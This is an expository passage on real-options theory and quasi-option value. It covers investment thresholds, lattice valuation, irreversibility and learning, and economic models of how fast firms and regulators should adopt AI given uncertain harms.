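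A power of V satisfies this equation. Try F(V) = AVᵐ, with A and m constant. Then VF′ is m times F, and V²F″ is m(m − 1) times F, so F drops out and leaves a quadratic equation for m:

½σ²m(m − 1) + (r − δ)m − r = 0.

The left side is −r when m = 0 and −δ when m = 1, so one root is negative and the other is greater than 1. The negative root would make the opportunity infinitely valuable as V approached zero. But a project whose value reaches zero stays there, and the right to start it is worthless, so only the larger root remains:

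m = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}.

Two conditions at the threshold determine the remaining unknowns, A and V*. The first, value matching, requires F(V*) = V* − I, because the firm exchanges the opportunity for the project minus its cost when it invests. The second, smooth pasting, requires F and V − I to have the same slope at V*, so F′(V*) = 1. If the slopes differed, the firm could do better by investing at a different value.

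With F = AVᵐ, smooth pasting becomes mAV*ᵐ⁻¹ = 1. Multiplying both sides by V* gives m × F(V*) = V*, and value matching turns this into m(V* − I) = V*. Hence

V* = I × m/(m − 1).

McDonald and Siegel reach the same formula in a way that makes smooth pasting easier to understand. Suppose the firm picks a trigger value C and invests when V first reaches C. It will then gain C − I, at an unknown date, and the average discount factor until that date is (V/C)ᵐ. A higher trigger brings a larger gain, but later. Suppose V and I are both 1 and m is 2. A trigger of 1.5 is worth 0.22 today, a trigger of 2 is worth 0.25, and a trigger of 3 is worth 0.22. The best trigger is V*, which is 2 here, and smooth pasting is the condition for choosing it.

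The table gives the results when the interest rate and the payout rate are both 4 per cent.

| Volatility | m | Threshold, as a multiple of cost | Value of the opportunity when V = I, per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.37 | 1.4 | $0.13 |
| 20% | 2 | 2 | $0.25 |
| 40% | 1.37 | 3.7 | $0.45 |

Under the ordinary NPV rule, all three projects would go ahead as soon as V exceeded I. Pindyck regards volatilities of 20 or 30 per cent as conservative for many projects, so the formula implies that V should exceed I by much more than a small safety margin. That conclusion assumes that the opportunity never expires and that the payout stays at 4 per cent, and both assumptions favour waiting.

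### What each parameter does

Higher volatility raises both the threshold for investing and the value of the opportunity to invest. A firm can therefore become more valuable while it invests less. Pindyck uses this to explain what oil companies did in the mid-1980s, when oil prices fell and became harder to predict. The companies paid more than ever for land with oil under it but spent less on developing it.

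A higher payout rate, δ, lowers the threshold, because the firm gives up more income by waiting. At a volatility of 20 per cent, raising δ from 4 to 8 per cent reduces the threshold from 2 to 1.4 times the cost. As δ grows without limit, the threshold approaches the cost, and the NPV rule becomes correct. If δ is zero, the firm loses nothing by waiting and never invests.

The effect of the interest rate, r, on the threshold depends on what is held constant. Pindyck fixes the payout rate and finds that a higher r raises the threshold, because the project's value must then grow faster and paying the construction cost later becomes cheaper. McDonald and Siegel fix the growth rate and find that a higher r lowers the threshold, because the payout rate rises and delay costs more. If r doubles to 8 per cent at 20 per cent volatility, the threshold rises from 2 to 2.8 in the first case and falls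 from 2 to 1.6 in the second. To predict how a rise in interest rates will affect investment, an analyst has to decide which of these rates stays fixed.

The threshold can exceed cost even without uncertainty. As volatility approaches zero, the formula gives V* = I × r/δ whenever r is greater than δ. With r at 4 per cent and δ at 2 per cent, the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost, even if it can foresee everything. This margin is simple option value again, so the whole margin above cost is a poor measure of the value of learning.

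McDonald and Siegel also allow for the chance that V suddenly drops to zero, for example because somebody invents a better product. This risk gives a firm less reason to wait. In their model, a 4 per cent yearly chance of such a loss has the same effect as adding 4 points to the interest rate with growth held fixed, so it would lower the threshold from 2 to 1.6.

Nobody can look up V, the value of a finished project, so Pindyck also works out a version in which the output price follows the random process and the firm can stop production at no cost whenever the price falls below its running cost. Suppose production costs $10 a unit, the plant costs $100 for each unit of yearly output, and r and δ are both 4 per cent. With no uncertainty, the firm should build once the price reaches $14. At 20 per cent volatility it should wait for $23.80, and at 40 per cent for $34.90. In this version, a higher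 payout rate δ raises the price at which the firm should build, because slower price growth makes the plant less valuable. If δ is 8 per cent and volatility is 20 per cent, that price is $29.20. The plant value at which the firm should build still falls as δ rises.

### Leaving, and coming back

The same reasoning applies to closing down. Abandoning a business can mean paying severance or restoring the land around a mine, and the owner gives up the chance to profit if prices recover. Pindyck describes a model that Avinash Dixit published in 1989, in which a firm pays one fixed sum to enter a market and another to leave it. Suppose that running costs are $10 a unit, entry costs $100, exit costs $50 and the firm discounts at 4 per cent. If the price never changed, the firm would enter above $14, which covers the running cost and interest on the entry cost, and leave below $8. Uncertainty about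 future prices raises the entry price above $14 and lowers the exit price below $8.

Between those two prices, a firm already in the market stays, possibly at a loss, and a firm outside it stays out. Economists call this hysteresis, meaning that an effect persists after its cause has gone. Many copper mines that opened during the high prices of the 1970s were still running in the mid-1980s, when copper was cheaper in real terms than at any time since the Great Depression. A closed mine can flood or cave in, and reopening it is expensive. The owners' reluctance to close also kept copper on the market and pushed the price down further.

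Pindyck also applies the idea to trade. Foreign firms that had paid to enter the US market when the dollar was strong had reason to stay after it weakened, which helps explain why the US trade deficit lasted. Such patterns fit the theory but don't prove it, since a manager who hates to admit failure would also keep an unprofitable mine open.

### When there is no formula

The threshold formula assumes that the opportunity lasts forever. If a patent or lease expires on a known date, the threshold falls as the date approaches, and analysts have to compute it numerically. They also need numerical methods if prices tend to return to a normal level, as copper prices may do because of the cost of mining. Majd and Pindyck (1987), in *Time to build, option value, and investment decisions*, solve numerically for a firm that can spend only a limited amount on construction each year and can stop partway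 through. Slower construction raises the value at which the firm should go ahead, because more can change before the project is finished.

The simplest numerical method is a lattice, a tree in which V moves up or down by a fixed percentage at each step. The analyst starts at the last date, when the firm will invest if V exceeds I and otherwise let the opportunity lapse. At each earlier point, the analyst compares V − I with the discounted average of the opportunity's two possible values at the next step, and records the larger.

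Suppose a project costs 100 and is worth 120 today, and the right to start it expires in two years. Volatility is 20 per cent, and r and δ are again 4 per cent. With yearly steps, V rises by 22.1 per cent with probability 0.45 or falls by 18.1 per cent with probability 0.55.

```
Today            In one year               In two years

179.0   invest, gain 79.0
                 146.6   invest, 46.6
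120              (waiting: 44.7)           120.0   invest, gain 20.0
invest: 20.0
wait:   24.7     98.2    wait, 8.7
                 (investing: −1.8)         80.4    let it lapse, 0
```

Waiting is worth 24.7 today and investing is worth 20, so the firm should wait. If the project were worth 150, the same tree would give 50 for investing at once and 48 for waiting, so the firm should invest. An owner whose right to invest never expired would wait until the project was worth 200. A tree with two steps is too coarse for serious work, but a computer can use hundreds of steps.

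Lattices become unwieldy when several things are uncertain at once, and simulation works better. The computer generates thousands of random histories and works backwards through them, estimating at each date what waiting is worth to a firm in a given position. Longstaff and Schwartz's widely used version, published in 2001, makes that estimate by least-squares regression.

### Probabilities, discount rates and volatility

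The derivation assumed that the firm does not mind risk. Pindyck shows that this assumption is unnecessary if the firm can trade something whose price moves exactly with the project's value. In the widget example, suppose the firm holds the right to build and sells 8.5 borrowed widgets, which it must return next year. If the price is then 150, the right is worth 850 and the widgets cost 1,275 to replace. If the price is 50, the right is worth nothing and the widgets cost 425. The position is worth −425 either way, so it carries no risk and must earn the interest rate. The lender charges 10 per widget for the year. After this charge, the position earns the interest rate only if the right is worth 386 today, the same value as before.

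With such a hedge, the project's value follows from market prices and doesn't depend on anyone's attitude to risk. Analysts usually calculate it using risk-neutral probabilities, under which traded assets would earn just the interest rate on average, and discount at that rate. The 0.45 and 0.55 in the lattice are risk-neutral probabilities and need not match anyone's forecast. If no traded asset provides such a hedge, as with a wholly new product, a firm has to use its own probabilities. Pindyck admits that theory then gives no correct discount rate without strong assumptions about people's preferences.

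It is an error to mix the two methods, for example by adjusting the probabilities for risk and then discounting at a rate that includes a risk premium. It is also an error to discount the opportunity at the project's own rate, because their risks differ. Since F is proportional to Vᵐ, a 1 per cent change in the project's value changes the opportunity's value by about m per cent. At 20 per cent volatility in the table above, the opportunity is twice as risky as the project.

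Volatility may be the hardest number to estimate, and the threshold is more sensitive to it than to any other. For oil or copper, analysts can take it from the prices of futures and options. For other projects, they often use the volatility of a similar company's shares, although a company with many projects is usually less volatile than any one of them. They also simulate the project's cash flows, but a careless simulation treats uncertainty that will take ten years to resolve as if it all resolved in the first year, which inflates the volatility. In *Response to Comments on Brandão et al. (2005)*, Brandão and colleagues accepted a criticism of how they had estimated volatility and changed their method. Textbooks are little help, since *Real Options and the Use of Discrete and Continuous* (2009) found that management writers, engineering economists and practitioners' guides all gave somewhat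 different answers about volatility and the interest rate.

The model may be wrong even if its inputs are right. Alexander and Chen (2018), in *Model Risk in Real Option Valuation*, drop the assumption that owners can hedge, and calculate what an opportunity is worth to owners with different attitudes to risk. They find that its value can fall as volatility rises and can rise with the cost of investing, contrary to the usual results. The value also depends on how large the project is compared with the owner's wealth and on how often the owner can act. For example, a company whose board meets once a month cannot invest the moment V reaches V*. McDonald and Siegel had already warned that risk aversion can reverse some of their own results.

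### Five answers for one gas field

Borison (2003) shows in *Real Options Analysis* how much these choices matter. A company can buy and develop a natural gas field for $175 million now, pay $20 million for the right to do so in two years, or do neither. Borison values the field using five methods that experts recommend. Amounts are in millions of dollars, before subtracting the prices.

| Method | Source of the numbers | Field | Right to buy later | Best choice |
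|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Share price of a similar gas company | 157 | 19 | Neither |
| Subjective | General industry figures, same formula | 225 | 71 | Right to buy later |
| Marketed asset disclaimer | The firm's own cash-flow forecast | 322 | 113 | Field now |
| Revised classic | The firm's own probabilities | 474 | 300 | Field now |
| Integrated | Market data for the gas price, the firm's judgement for the amount of gas | 225 | 125 | Right to buy later |

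The classic method treats the field as a slice of a company listed on the stock exchange. Borison objects that no listed company shares the risks of one particular field. The marketed asset disclaimer instead treats the firm's own estimate of NPV as if it were a market price. Borison compares this to a firm that drills for buried IBM share certificates and values them by forecasting IBM's business instead of looking up the share price. The revised classic method classifies every project as dominated by either market risks or private risks. Borison prefers the integrated method of James Smith and Robert Nau, which uses market prices for traded risks and the firm's judgement for the rest.

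The case for the integrated method is strong, but the methods disagree less than the spread of results suggests, because their inputs also differ. The classic calculation uses the proven amount of gas, 100 billion cubic feet, while the last three use the geologists' average of 145 billion. Scaling the classic calculation up to 145 billion would raise the field's value to about 227, well above its price, though the comparison company may also own more gas than it has proved. The forecast behind the 322 figure uses a discount rate of 13 per cent, while the one behind the 474 figure uses the risk-free rate.

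The first two methods also leave out the payout lost by waiting. Under the subjective method, the right to buy later is worth 71 million, only 1 million more than the field is worth after costs. A payout rate of 1 per cent would cut the value of that right to about 67 million, making it better to buy the field now.

Tom Copeland and Vladimir Antikarov, who devised the marketed asset disclaimer, had defended it by arguing that it assumes no more than ordinary NPV does. This is only partly true. An analyst can choose a discount rate for NPV using a traded asset whose returns are as sensitive to the overall market as the project's. Hedging an option requires a closer match, an asset that tracks the project's returns in every circumstance. Without one, the result is an estimate of what the option would sell for if it were traded, and no trader can force the price to that level. Copeland and Antikarov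 (2005) responded to the demand for one accepted procedure with a four-step method, set out in *Real Options*, that still starts from the project's NPV without flexibility. Borison's *A Response to "Real Options"* (2005) followed in the same issue. Later work such as *Reconciling Real Option Models* has tried to combine market and private risks in one model, which is closer to Borison's position.

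Some specialists doubted that firms needed a new method. In *Much Ado About Options?*, Smith (1999) observed that writers were hailing a revolution although decision analysts had worked on similar problems since the 1960s. The lattice above supports this view because it is an ordinary decision tree apart from its risk-neutral probabilities.

### When a sequence of choices is not an option

All these calculations assume that a firm will drop a project when the news is bad. Adner and Levinthal (2004) argue in *What Is Not a Real Option* that this is often false, and that investing in stages does not by itself create an option. The holder of a share option can't influence the share price, can look it up at any time, and has a date by which to decide. A team developing a new technology can influence the project's value, can't look that value up, and has no set date by which to decide. No failed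 trial can prove that the idea will never work, so the team can try another market if the product fails in one, or ask for another year if it misses a technical target.

The people involved also have different interests. The project is one of many bets for a senior executive, but closing it may end its manager's career. Staff at one high-technology firm used the name "death row" for projects that the company had decided to end but repeatedly allowed to continue.

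If the firm in the widget factory example waits but then builds whatever the price, waiting is worth 273 instead of 386, which is less than the 300 from building at once. Waiting is still better than building at once if the firm builds after bad news less than about three-quarters of the time. But a valuation that assumes the firm will abandon a project after bad news overstates the value of every project the firm cannot bring itself to stop.

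Adner and Levinthal propose fixing the target market, the milestones and the deadline before the project begins, but a team that must stop on schedule can't follow up accidental discoveries. They therefore think real options suit foreign factories and licences better than open-ended research. In *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004), they complained that their critics treated abandonment as only a problem of implementation and ignored this trade-off. Chintakananda, McIntyre and Tong, in *Real Options* (2024), still found challenges in deciding when firms should use the approach.

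Adner and Levinthal also propose a way to tell whether a firm is really using options. If it is, its projects should end earlier and more often than those of other firms, so a researcher should look at which projects the firm stops as well as which it starts.

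## Asking whether the information comes from waiting or from acting

In the calculations so far, news arrives whether or not the decision maker acts. The biologists survey the valley while the officials wait, and the price of widgets changes whether or not the firm has built its factory. Economists call this independent learning, which Graham-Tomasi defines formally as the case where the information a decision maker will receive does not depend on the action they choose. In other cases learning is dependent, meaning that the action itself produces the information. An oil company, for example, may have to drill to find out how much oil is under the seabed.

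The difference matters because holding back has no quasi-option value (QOV) if it brings no news.

### Freeman's objection

In *The quasi-option value of irreversible development*, Freeman (1984) challenged Arrow and Fisher, arguing that QOV could be negative even with independent learning, and that if planners can learn only by developing some of the land, the prospect of learning is a reason to develop. Miller and Lad independently made the second point the same year.

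Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*, rejected the first point and accepted the second. They thought Freeman had confused QOV with the net benefit of preservation. The two differ for the project that costs 1 and pays 0 or 4. At β = 0.5, its QOV is 0.25, but waiting is worth 0.25 less than acting at once.

On the second point, they agreed that dependent learning strengthens the case for some development. They argued that how much it matters in practice depends on whether development is the only way to get the information, and on how much development is needed to get it.

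Whether development is the only way to get the information depends on what is uncertain. If planners don't know how much oil lies off the California coast, somebody will probably have to drill exploratory wells. But in most of the decisions economists have analyzed using QOV, the main uncertainty is about what development would destroy, and scientists can study that without developing anything. For example, Fisher and Hanemann note that a deliberate search high in the Sierra de Manantlán found the wild relative of corn, and that converting the land to modern crops would have wiped out the plant's potential benefit. Such research still costs money, and somebody has to commission it.

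Freeman assumed that any amount of development, however small, reveals everything. Fisher and Hanemann replied that the best policy depends on the "information production function", the relation between the amount of development and the amount learned. If developing the first few acres reveals only part of the information, an intermediate amount of development may be best. In the published version of their reply (1987), they call the finding that QOV is positive "surprisingly robust" to different assumptions about learning. When learning requires some development, however, the gain comes from developing a little first, and a planner who leaves the land entirely undeveloped gets none of it.

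### What a trial is worth

At β = 0.9, the same project is worth 1 if started now. Waiting is worth 1.35 if it brings news and 0.9 if it doesn't, so without news QOV is zero and acting now is better.

A small trial can change this. If the trial reveals the payoff by the second date, a plan that starts with it is worth 1.35 minus the trial's cost. This is better than full commitment if the trial costs less than 0.35, the value of information in the two-date model.

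Sometimes the trial is a piece of the project itself. Suppose the decision maker can carry out any fraction f now and decide about the rest later. If even a tiny fraction reveals the payoff, the best f is as small as possible, and the plan is worth almost 1.35. But suppose a fraction f reveals the payoff only with probability f. The plan is then worth

f × 1 + (1 − f) × [1.35f + 0.9(1 − f)],

which is highest when f is about 0.61. At that point it is worth 1.07, barely more than full commitment. A smaller start would teach too little, and a larger one would leave too little of the project to decide about. So the same project can call for a token start or for building most of it at once, depending only on the information production function.

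### When a trial is a true option

A trial is a true option if its cost is limited and the organisation can still choose whether to go ahead afterwards. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, takes similar conditions from Adner and Levinthal's work on projects that nobody stops. As with the widget factory, the gain from a trial disappears if bad news seldom stops the project. Here, even a free trial is worse than acting at once if the organisation goes ahead after more than seven out of every nine bad results.

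Some trials gradually commit people to a project even when everyone acts sensibly. Suppose a project costs 1, and a trial that builds 40 per cent of it reveals that the payoff will be 0.7. Nobody would have paid 1 for this at the start, but finishing now costs only 0.6, so finishing is the right choice. Retraining staff or dismantling the old system during a trial has the same effect, because it makes going back more expensive. Other trials have no limit on the harm they can do. A field trial of an organism that can spread on its own, for example, may cause the harm it was meant to test for.

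MichaelA (2023), in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, suggests piloting a version of a risky action that has less upside but is safer or easier to undo. The pilot can show the benefits and harms of the full action, and how reversible the full action is. In *Valuing Options to Learn*, Murto (2004) considers a firm that can pay to resolve an uncertainty, and treats it as owning an "option to learn" as well as the option to invest. If the value of the project also changes over time, the firm has to choose when to resolve the uncertainty.

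In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) propose a policy for new algorithms that gives the regulator a real choice after a trial. The regulator first decides whether to release an algorithm immediately or try it in a "sandbox", a restricted setting. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to release the algorithm to the public or withdraw it. They find that a tax on expected harm would work less well, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what developers believe.

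### Learning by waiting: Acemoglu and Lensman

Economists differ on the same point when they ask how fast a society should adopt a technology that might do lasting harm. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that society learns by waiting. In their model, every sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one, such as generative AI, whose output grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. A disaster would become apparent at a random date that does not depend on how many sectors have adopted the technology, and each year without one makes a disaster less likely.

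Adoption is partly irreversible. When a disaster strikes, each sector using the new technology has probability η of being unable to switch back, in which case the damage is permanent. The paper mentions schools as a possible example, since it may be impossible to remove language models from classrooms even if it becomes clear that they harm learning.

Let Q_O and Q_N be a sector's output with the old and new technologies, g_O and g_N their growth rates, and r the discount rate. Let μ be the current probability that a disaster will ever happen and λ the yearly rate at which it would strike. If damage is D times the new technology's output, and D is at least 1, the sector should adopt when

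Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(r − g_O) + (D − 1)Q_N/(r − g_N)].

The left side is the extra output from adopting now. On the right, μλη is the yearly chance of getting stuck, and the bracket is the present value of what the sector would then lose.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20 per cent, and half the adopting sectors could not switch back. If there is a disaster, it takes 20 years on average to appear, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The discount rate is 4 per cent and the old technology grows at 2 per cent. The least dangerous sectors should adopt first, and adoption should start slowly and then speed up. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 per cent, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 per cent.

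A faster-growing technology should spread more slowly here because the damage grows with the technology. A permanent loss that starts at 1 a year has a present value of about 71 if it grows at 2.6 per cent, and 500 if it grows at 3.8 per cent. By the formula, the first sectors adopt the faster-growing technology sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, but by year 30 it has reached only 14 per cent of sectors instead of 29. These results depend on the damage being larger than the technology's whole output. If the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner, although adoption should still be gradual.

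Private firms adopt the technology too early because they ignore part of the harm to others. They may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors, since a dangerous use can be very profitable. A tax on each sector equal to the expected harm that its firms ignore would correct both problems. A uniform tax can delay adoption but cannot change the order. If the government can't tax each sector separately, banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough can be better than leaving firms alone. Acemoglu and Lensman also call this policy a sandbox, although it does not involve a trial.

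### Learning from use: Gans

*How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans 2025) assumes that people discover harms by using the technology. The model has two periods. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b and, if AI is harmful, a larger damage d. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the level of adoption, which ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (full).

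Without learning, a regulator should adopt AI only if the probability of harm is below b/d. If adoption is reversible and use teaches, the limit rises to

(1 + β)b/(d + βb).

(The 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but the sums in its proof give a plus.) The regulator should adopt fully at once below this limit and not adopt at all above it.

If adoption can never fall, the regulator has to weigh what it would learn from use against the risk of being stuck with too much adoption. The table gives the best level of first-period adoption when b is 1, d is 4 and β is 0.9. The last column assumes that laboratory tests settle the question by the second period, whatever the level of adoption.

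| Probability of harm | No learning | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible | Laboratory learning, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| 20% | Full | Full | 69% | None |
| 28% | None | Full | 42% | None |
| 35% | None | Full | None | None |
| 45% | None | None | None | None |

At 20 per cent, an optimistic regulator who would otherwise adopt AI fully should hold some adoption back. At 28 per cent, a pessimistic regulator who would otherwise adopt none should adopt some to learn from it. At 35 per cent, what the regulator would learn from using AI is no longer worth the risk of permanent damage.

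Gans thinks laboratory tests suit drugs and building materials better than technologies that change how people behave. A test may show that generative AI makes students' work harder to assess, but not how schools and students will eventually adapt. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary from the journal *Economic Policy*, lists misinformation and the replacement of workers as other harms that are hard to assess without real deployment.

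In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), a newspaper-style commentary, Gans recommends more small-scale experiments while the damage can still be limited. The advice is sensible but does not follow from the model, in which 5 per cent adoption has only a 5 per cent chance of revealing a harm, and the best level of adoption, when it is reversible, is always all or nothing. Small experiments are worthwhile if the first few users reveal much more than their share, as in Freeman's version of dependent learning.

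### Learning both ways: Koh and Sanguanmoo

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. In its model, a firm chooses the level of a technology at each date and can never lower it. Raising the level produces information, and so does the passage of time at a given level. The two can interact, for example if a side effect appears only after people have used the technology widely for several years.

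The firm may know more than the regulator, but it is too willing to take risks because it ignores some of the harm to society or gets a disproportionate share of the gains. Koh and Sanguanmoo ask which policy guarantees the best worst-case result when the regulator doesn't know what the firm will learn or exactly what the firm wants.

They propose an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator caps the technology at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology directly, given what it knows by then. The firm pays no tax or penalty at or below the cap. A firm that wants to go faster therefore stops at the regulator's preferred level. If the firm chooses to go slower, society also benefits, because a firm that is too willing to take risks would hold back only for good reason.

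Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, with a finite number of technology levels, this is the only policy that has the guarantee and that a regulator will never later have reason to replace. However, the guarantee depends on the firm being too bold. A cap would not help if a firm held back a useful technology because it could not profit from it.

### Why the advice differs

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a sector that holds back loses some output but learns just as much, whereas in Gans's model holding back also delays the discovery of any harm. Most of the disagreement comes from this difference in assumptions, as the last two columns of the table show. At a 20 per cent probability of harm, with the same benefits, damage and irreversibility, the best level of adoption is 69 per cent if people learn from use and zero if they learn in the laboratory.

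Acemoglu and Lensman concede that people might learn about misuse from early adoption, which could justify experiments in a few sectors, though early adoption might also increase the risks. Koh and Sanguanmoo's result holds for any mixture of learning from use and learning from waiting, but it gives only the form of the policy. To set the cap, the regulator still has to judge how much people will learn from each.

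Because no single answer is likely to fit every harm, Fisher and Hanemann's two questions are a better starting point than a general rule to speed up or slow down. If researchers can find a harm before release, the argument for adopting the technology to learn about it no longer applies. If the harm appears only in use, the regulator needs to know how much use would reveal it and whether people could still withdraw the technology by then.

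### Deploy, pilot or wait

A firm considering AI for its own work faces a smaller version of this problem. In Tewari's model, it can deploy AI now, run a pilot, or wait. The quality of the best available AI, which Tewari calls the frontier, will improve by an uncertain amount. The firm will see the improvement whatever it does, so learning about the frontier is independent. The pilot builds skills inside the firm, such as preparing data and checking the AI's output.

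Deployment has a sunk cost and earns money immediately, but the installed system captures only a share of later improvements. A firm that waits will deploy next period only if the new frontier makes deployment profitable. A pilot costs money and earns nothing now, but it makes later deployment more profitable, and the firm can still decide against deploying.

The table uses Tewari's illustrative numbers, with today's frontier set at 1. Deployment costs 2, a pilot costs 0.12, and β is 0.95.

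| Expected frontier next period | Share of improvement captured | Deploy | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 20% | −0.174 | −0.103 | 0.000 |
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

A pilot is better than waiting if it costs less than the present value of the expected gain in later profit from the skills it builds. That value is about 0.02, 0.22 and 0.69 for the three expected frontiers. To be the best choice, the pilot must also be worth more than immediate deployment.

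Deploying now is best if the installed system captures enough of the later improvement. With these numbers, it needs to capture about 66 per cent at an expected frontier of 1.4, 48 per cent at 1.8 and 73 per cent at 2.4. Faster progress can therefore make a firm less willing to commit today, even though it makes AI more valuable. Greater uncertainty about the frontier, with its average unchanged, raises the value of waiting and piloting but does not change the value of deploying.

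Tewari, who works at an investment firm focused on AI, did not estimate these numbers from real firms. The model also tends to understate the case for early deployment, because a firm that has deployed cannot pay again for a better system. In the model, the skills gained from a pilot are known in advance, but real pilots often show whether AI is useful for the task at all. Adding that information would make pilots more valuable, provided the firm acts on it. Tewari advises firms to specify which results would lead them to deploy and which to abandon the project.

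## Deciding when waiting also closes off options

In the dam and factory examples, waiting kept every option open, but in many decisions waiting closes some off. A government that delays cutting carbon dioxide emissions avoids spending money it might regret, but the gas emitted in the meantime stays in the air for about a century. Both choices are partly irreversible, so it is no longer obvious which one the irreversibility effect favors. Even when only one choice is irreversible, people who expect to learn more should not always commit less today.

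### All-or-nothing and graded choices

The claim holds for an all-or-nothing choice. News can raise the value of holding back, as the proof that QOV is never negative shows, but it doesn't change the value of committing. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, extends this to partial news. If holding back is best when officials expect a less informative survey, it is still best when they expect a more informative one.

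Choosing how much to commit differs from an all-or-nothing choice because news is useful at every level of commitment short of the maximum. Whether to commit less when expecting news depends on whether that prospect makes one more unit of commitment less attractive, and it may make it more attractive.

In one of Epstein's models, a firm must buy its capital now and hire its workers next period, before it sells its product at an uncertain price. Suppose, for illustration, that output is the fourth root of capital times the square root of labour, and that the price will be 50 or 150 with equal chance. A firm that will learn the price before hiring should buy 56 per cent more capital than one that will learn it only afterwards. The capital is sunk in either case, but the informed firm can hire many workers when the price is high and few when it is low, so it gets more out of each machine. If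 labour could easily replace capital, the result would reverse, because the firm could start with a small plant and make up for it by hiring.

### Epstein's condition

Epstein calls one source of information better than another if it lets everyone do at least as well, whatever decision they face. Better information makes later beliefs more spread out without changing their average. Someone who thinks a habitat has a 50 per cent chance of being valuable will still think so next year if no news comes. With perfect news, they will put the chance at either 0 or 100 per cent.

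Let c be today's commitment, b(c) its benefit today and p the later belief. J(c, p) is the best expected welfare the decision maker can then achieve, and J_c is the change in it from a little more commitment today. The best c satisfies

b′(c) + E[J_c(c, p)] = 0.

Better information affects this equation only by spreading out p. If J_c is concave in p (its graph bends downwards), spreading out p lowers the average of J_c, so the decision maker should commit less. If J_c is convex in p, the average rises and they should commit more. If it is neither, whether they should commit more or less depends on the particular news and odds.

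Epstein's example of farms and highways meets the condition for committing less. A planner can pave farmland now or later but can never turn a road back into a farm. Suppose that next period an acre of farmland will be worth either 3 more or 3 less than an acre of road, with equal chance. If the planner learns nothing before then, paving one more acre today does no harm on average next period. If the planner will learn which is worth more, the average harm is 1.5, because half the time they will want the acre back and lose 3, and otherwise they would have paved it anyway. The harm from paving is the larger of zero and a straight-line function of beliefs, which makes J_c concave.

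The news matters only if it could change what the planner would do. If every possible survey result would leave them wanting more farmland than remains, a better survey doesn't change how much they should pave today. Epstein finds the same pattern for a producer who can order machines early at a low price or late at a higher one. The more informative the news that will arrive in between, the smaller the early order should be.

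Expecting to learn more later can raise or lower the amount a person should save now. Spending is irreversible because the money can no longer be invested. Suppose a person has 100 to spend over three periods and values each period equally. Savings keep their value until the second period, then either quadruple or fall to a quarter of their value, with equal probability. The table shows how much the person should spend in the first period, with and without learning the return before choosing how much to spend in the second. Relative risk aversion measures how much the person dislikes gambles over a given percentage of their wealth.

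| Relative risk aversion | Spend now, no news | Spend now, news coming |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28.1 | 26.2 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 28.9 | 29.7 |

News lets the person use savings better, which is a reason to save more. But it also makes them better off in the future on average, which is a reason to worry less and spend more now. The two effects cancel when relative risk aversion is 1. Above 1, the second effect is stronger, so a person who expects to learn should spend more now, which is the larger irreversible choice.

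### When scientific progress justifies precaution

The same threshold of 1 appears in a model of environmental harm. According to the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing a threat of serious and irreversible damage should not postpone cost-effective prevention because they lack full scientific certainty. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) ask whether the prospect of better science is a reason to do more prevention now.

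In their model, people consume a product that may turn out to be toxic. They consume c₁ now and c₂ later, and a share s of the first amount is still harmful in the second period. Welfare is

u(c₁) + E v(c₂ − x(sc₁ + c₂)),

where u and v are the utility functions for the two periods and x is the uncertain toxicity. Scientists learn something about x between the periods. Asbestos, radiation and greenhouse gases all have this structure, because the harm depends on accumulated exposure.

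Better science allows people to adjust their later consumption to the danger. This makes them better off on average, which is a reason to consume more today. But their later exposure also varies more, because they consume a lot after reassuring news and little after bad news. Economists use prudence, −v‴/v″, to measure how strongly people want to guard against such future risk. Gollier and colleagues show that better science justifies lower consumption today if prudence is more than twice absolute risk aversion, −v″/v′. For people with constant relative risk aversion, this condition holds when their relative risk aversion is below 1.

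The condition determines whether better science lowers or raises optimal consumption today if the risk is small, if toxicity has only two possible values, or if the utility function belongs to a family that includes constant relative risk aversion. For any other utility function, better science lowers optimal consumption today in some cases and raises it in others.

The results so far don't require irreversibility. Gollier and colleagues add it by ruling out negative consumption in the second period, so that nobody can remove the toxic stock faster than it decays. This gives people another reason to consume less today, since very bad news might make them want to remove some of the stock. In their numerical example, toxicity is either 0.8 or 1.15, and a scientific signal may shift the odds from even to 70:30. At a relative risk aversion of 0.5, the signal cuts optimal consumption today from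 10 to less than 2, and the cut is smaller without irreversibility. At a relative risk aversion of 2, the two effects conflict, and better science can raise or lower consumption today depending on how good the science already is.

Published estimates of relative risk aversion range from 0.1 to 100, and it would take a value of about 30 to explain why shares have earned so much more than safe bonds. Values above 1 are therefore easy to defend, and at those values this argument for precaution fails unless the irreversibility is strong enough to outweigh the effect of risk aversion. For reasons like this, Gollier and Treich later concluded that the rule "more uncertainty, more flexibility" has a weak economic basis. But the theorem concerns only the extra precaution that expected learning would justify, so a substance can still be dangerous enough to restrict today, whatever scientists may discover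 later.

### Sunk abatement and locked-in damage

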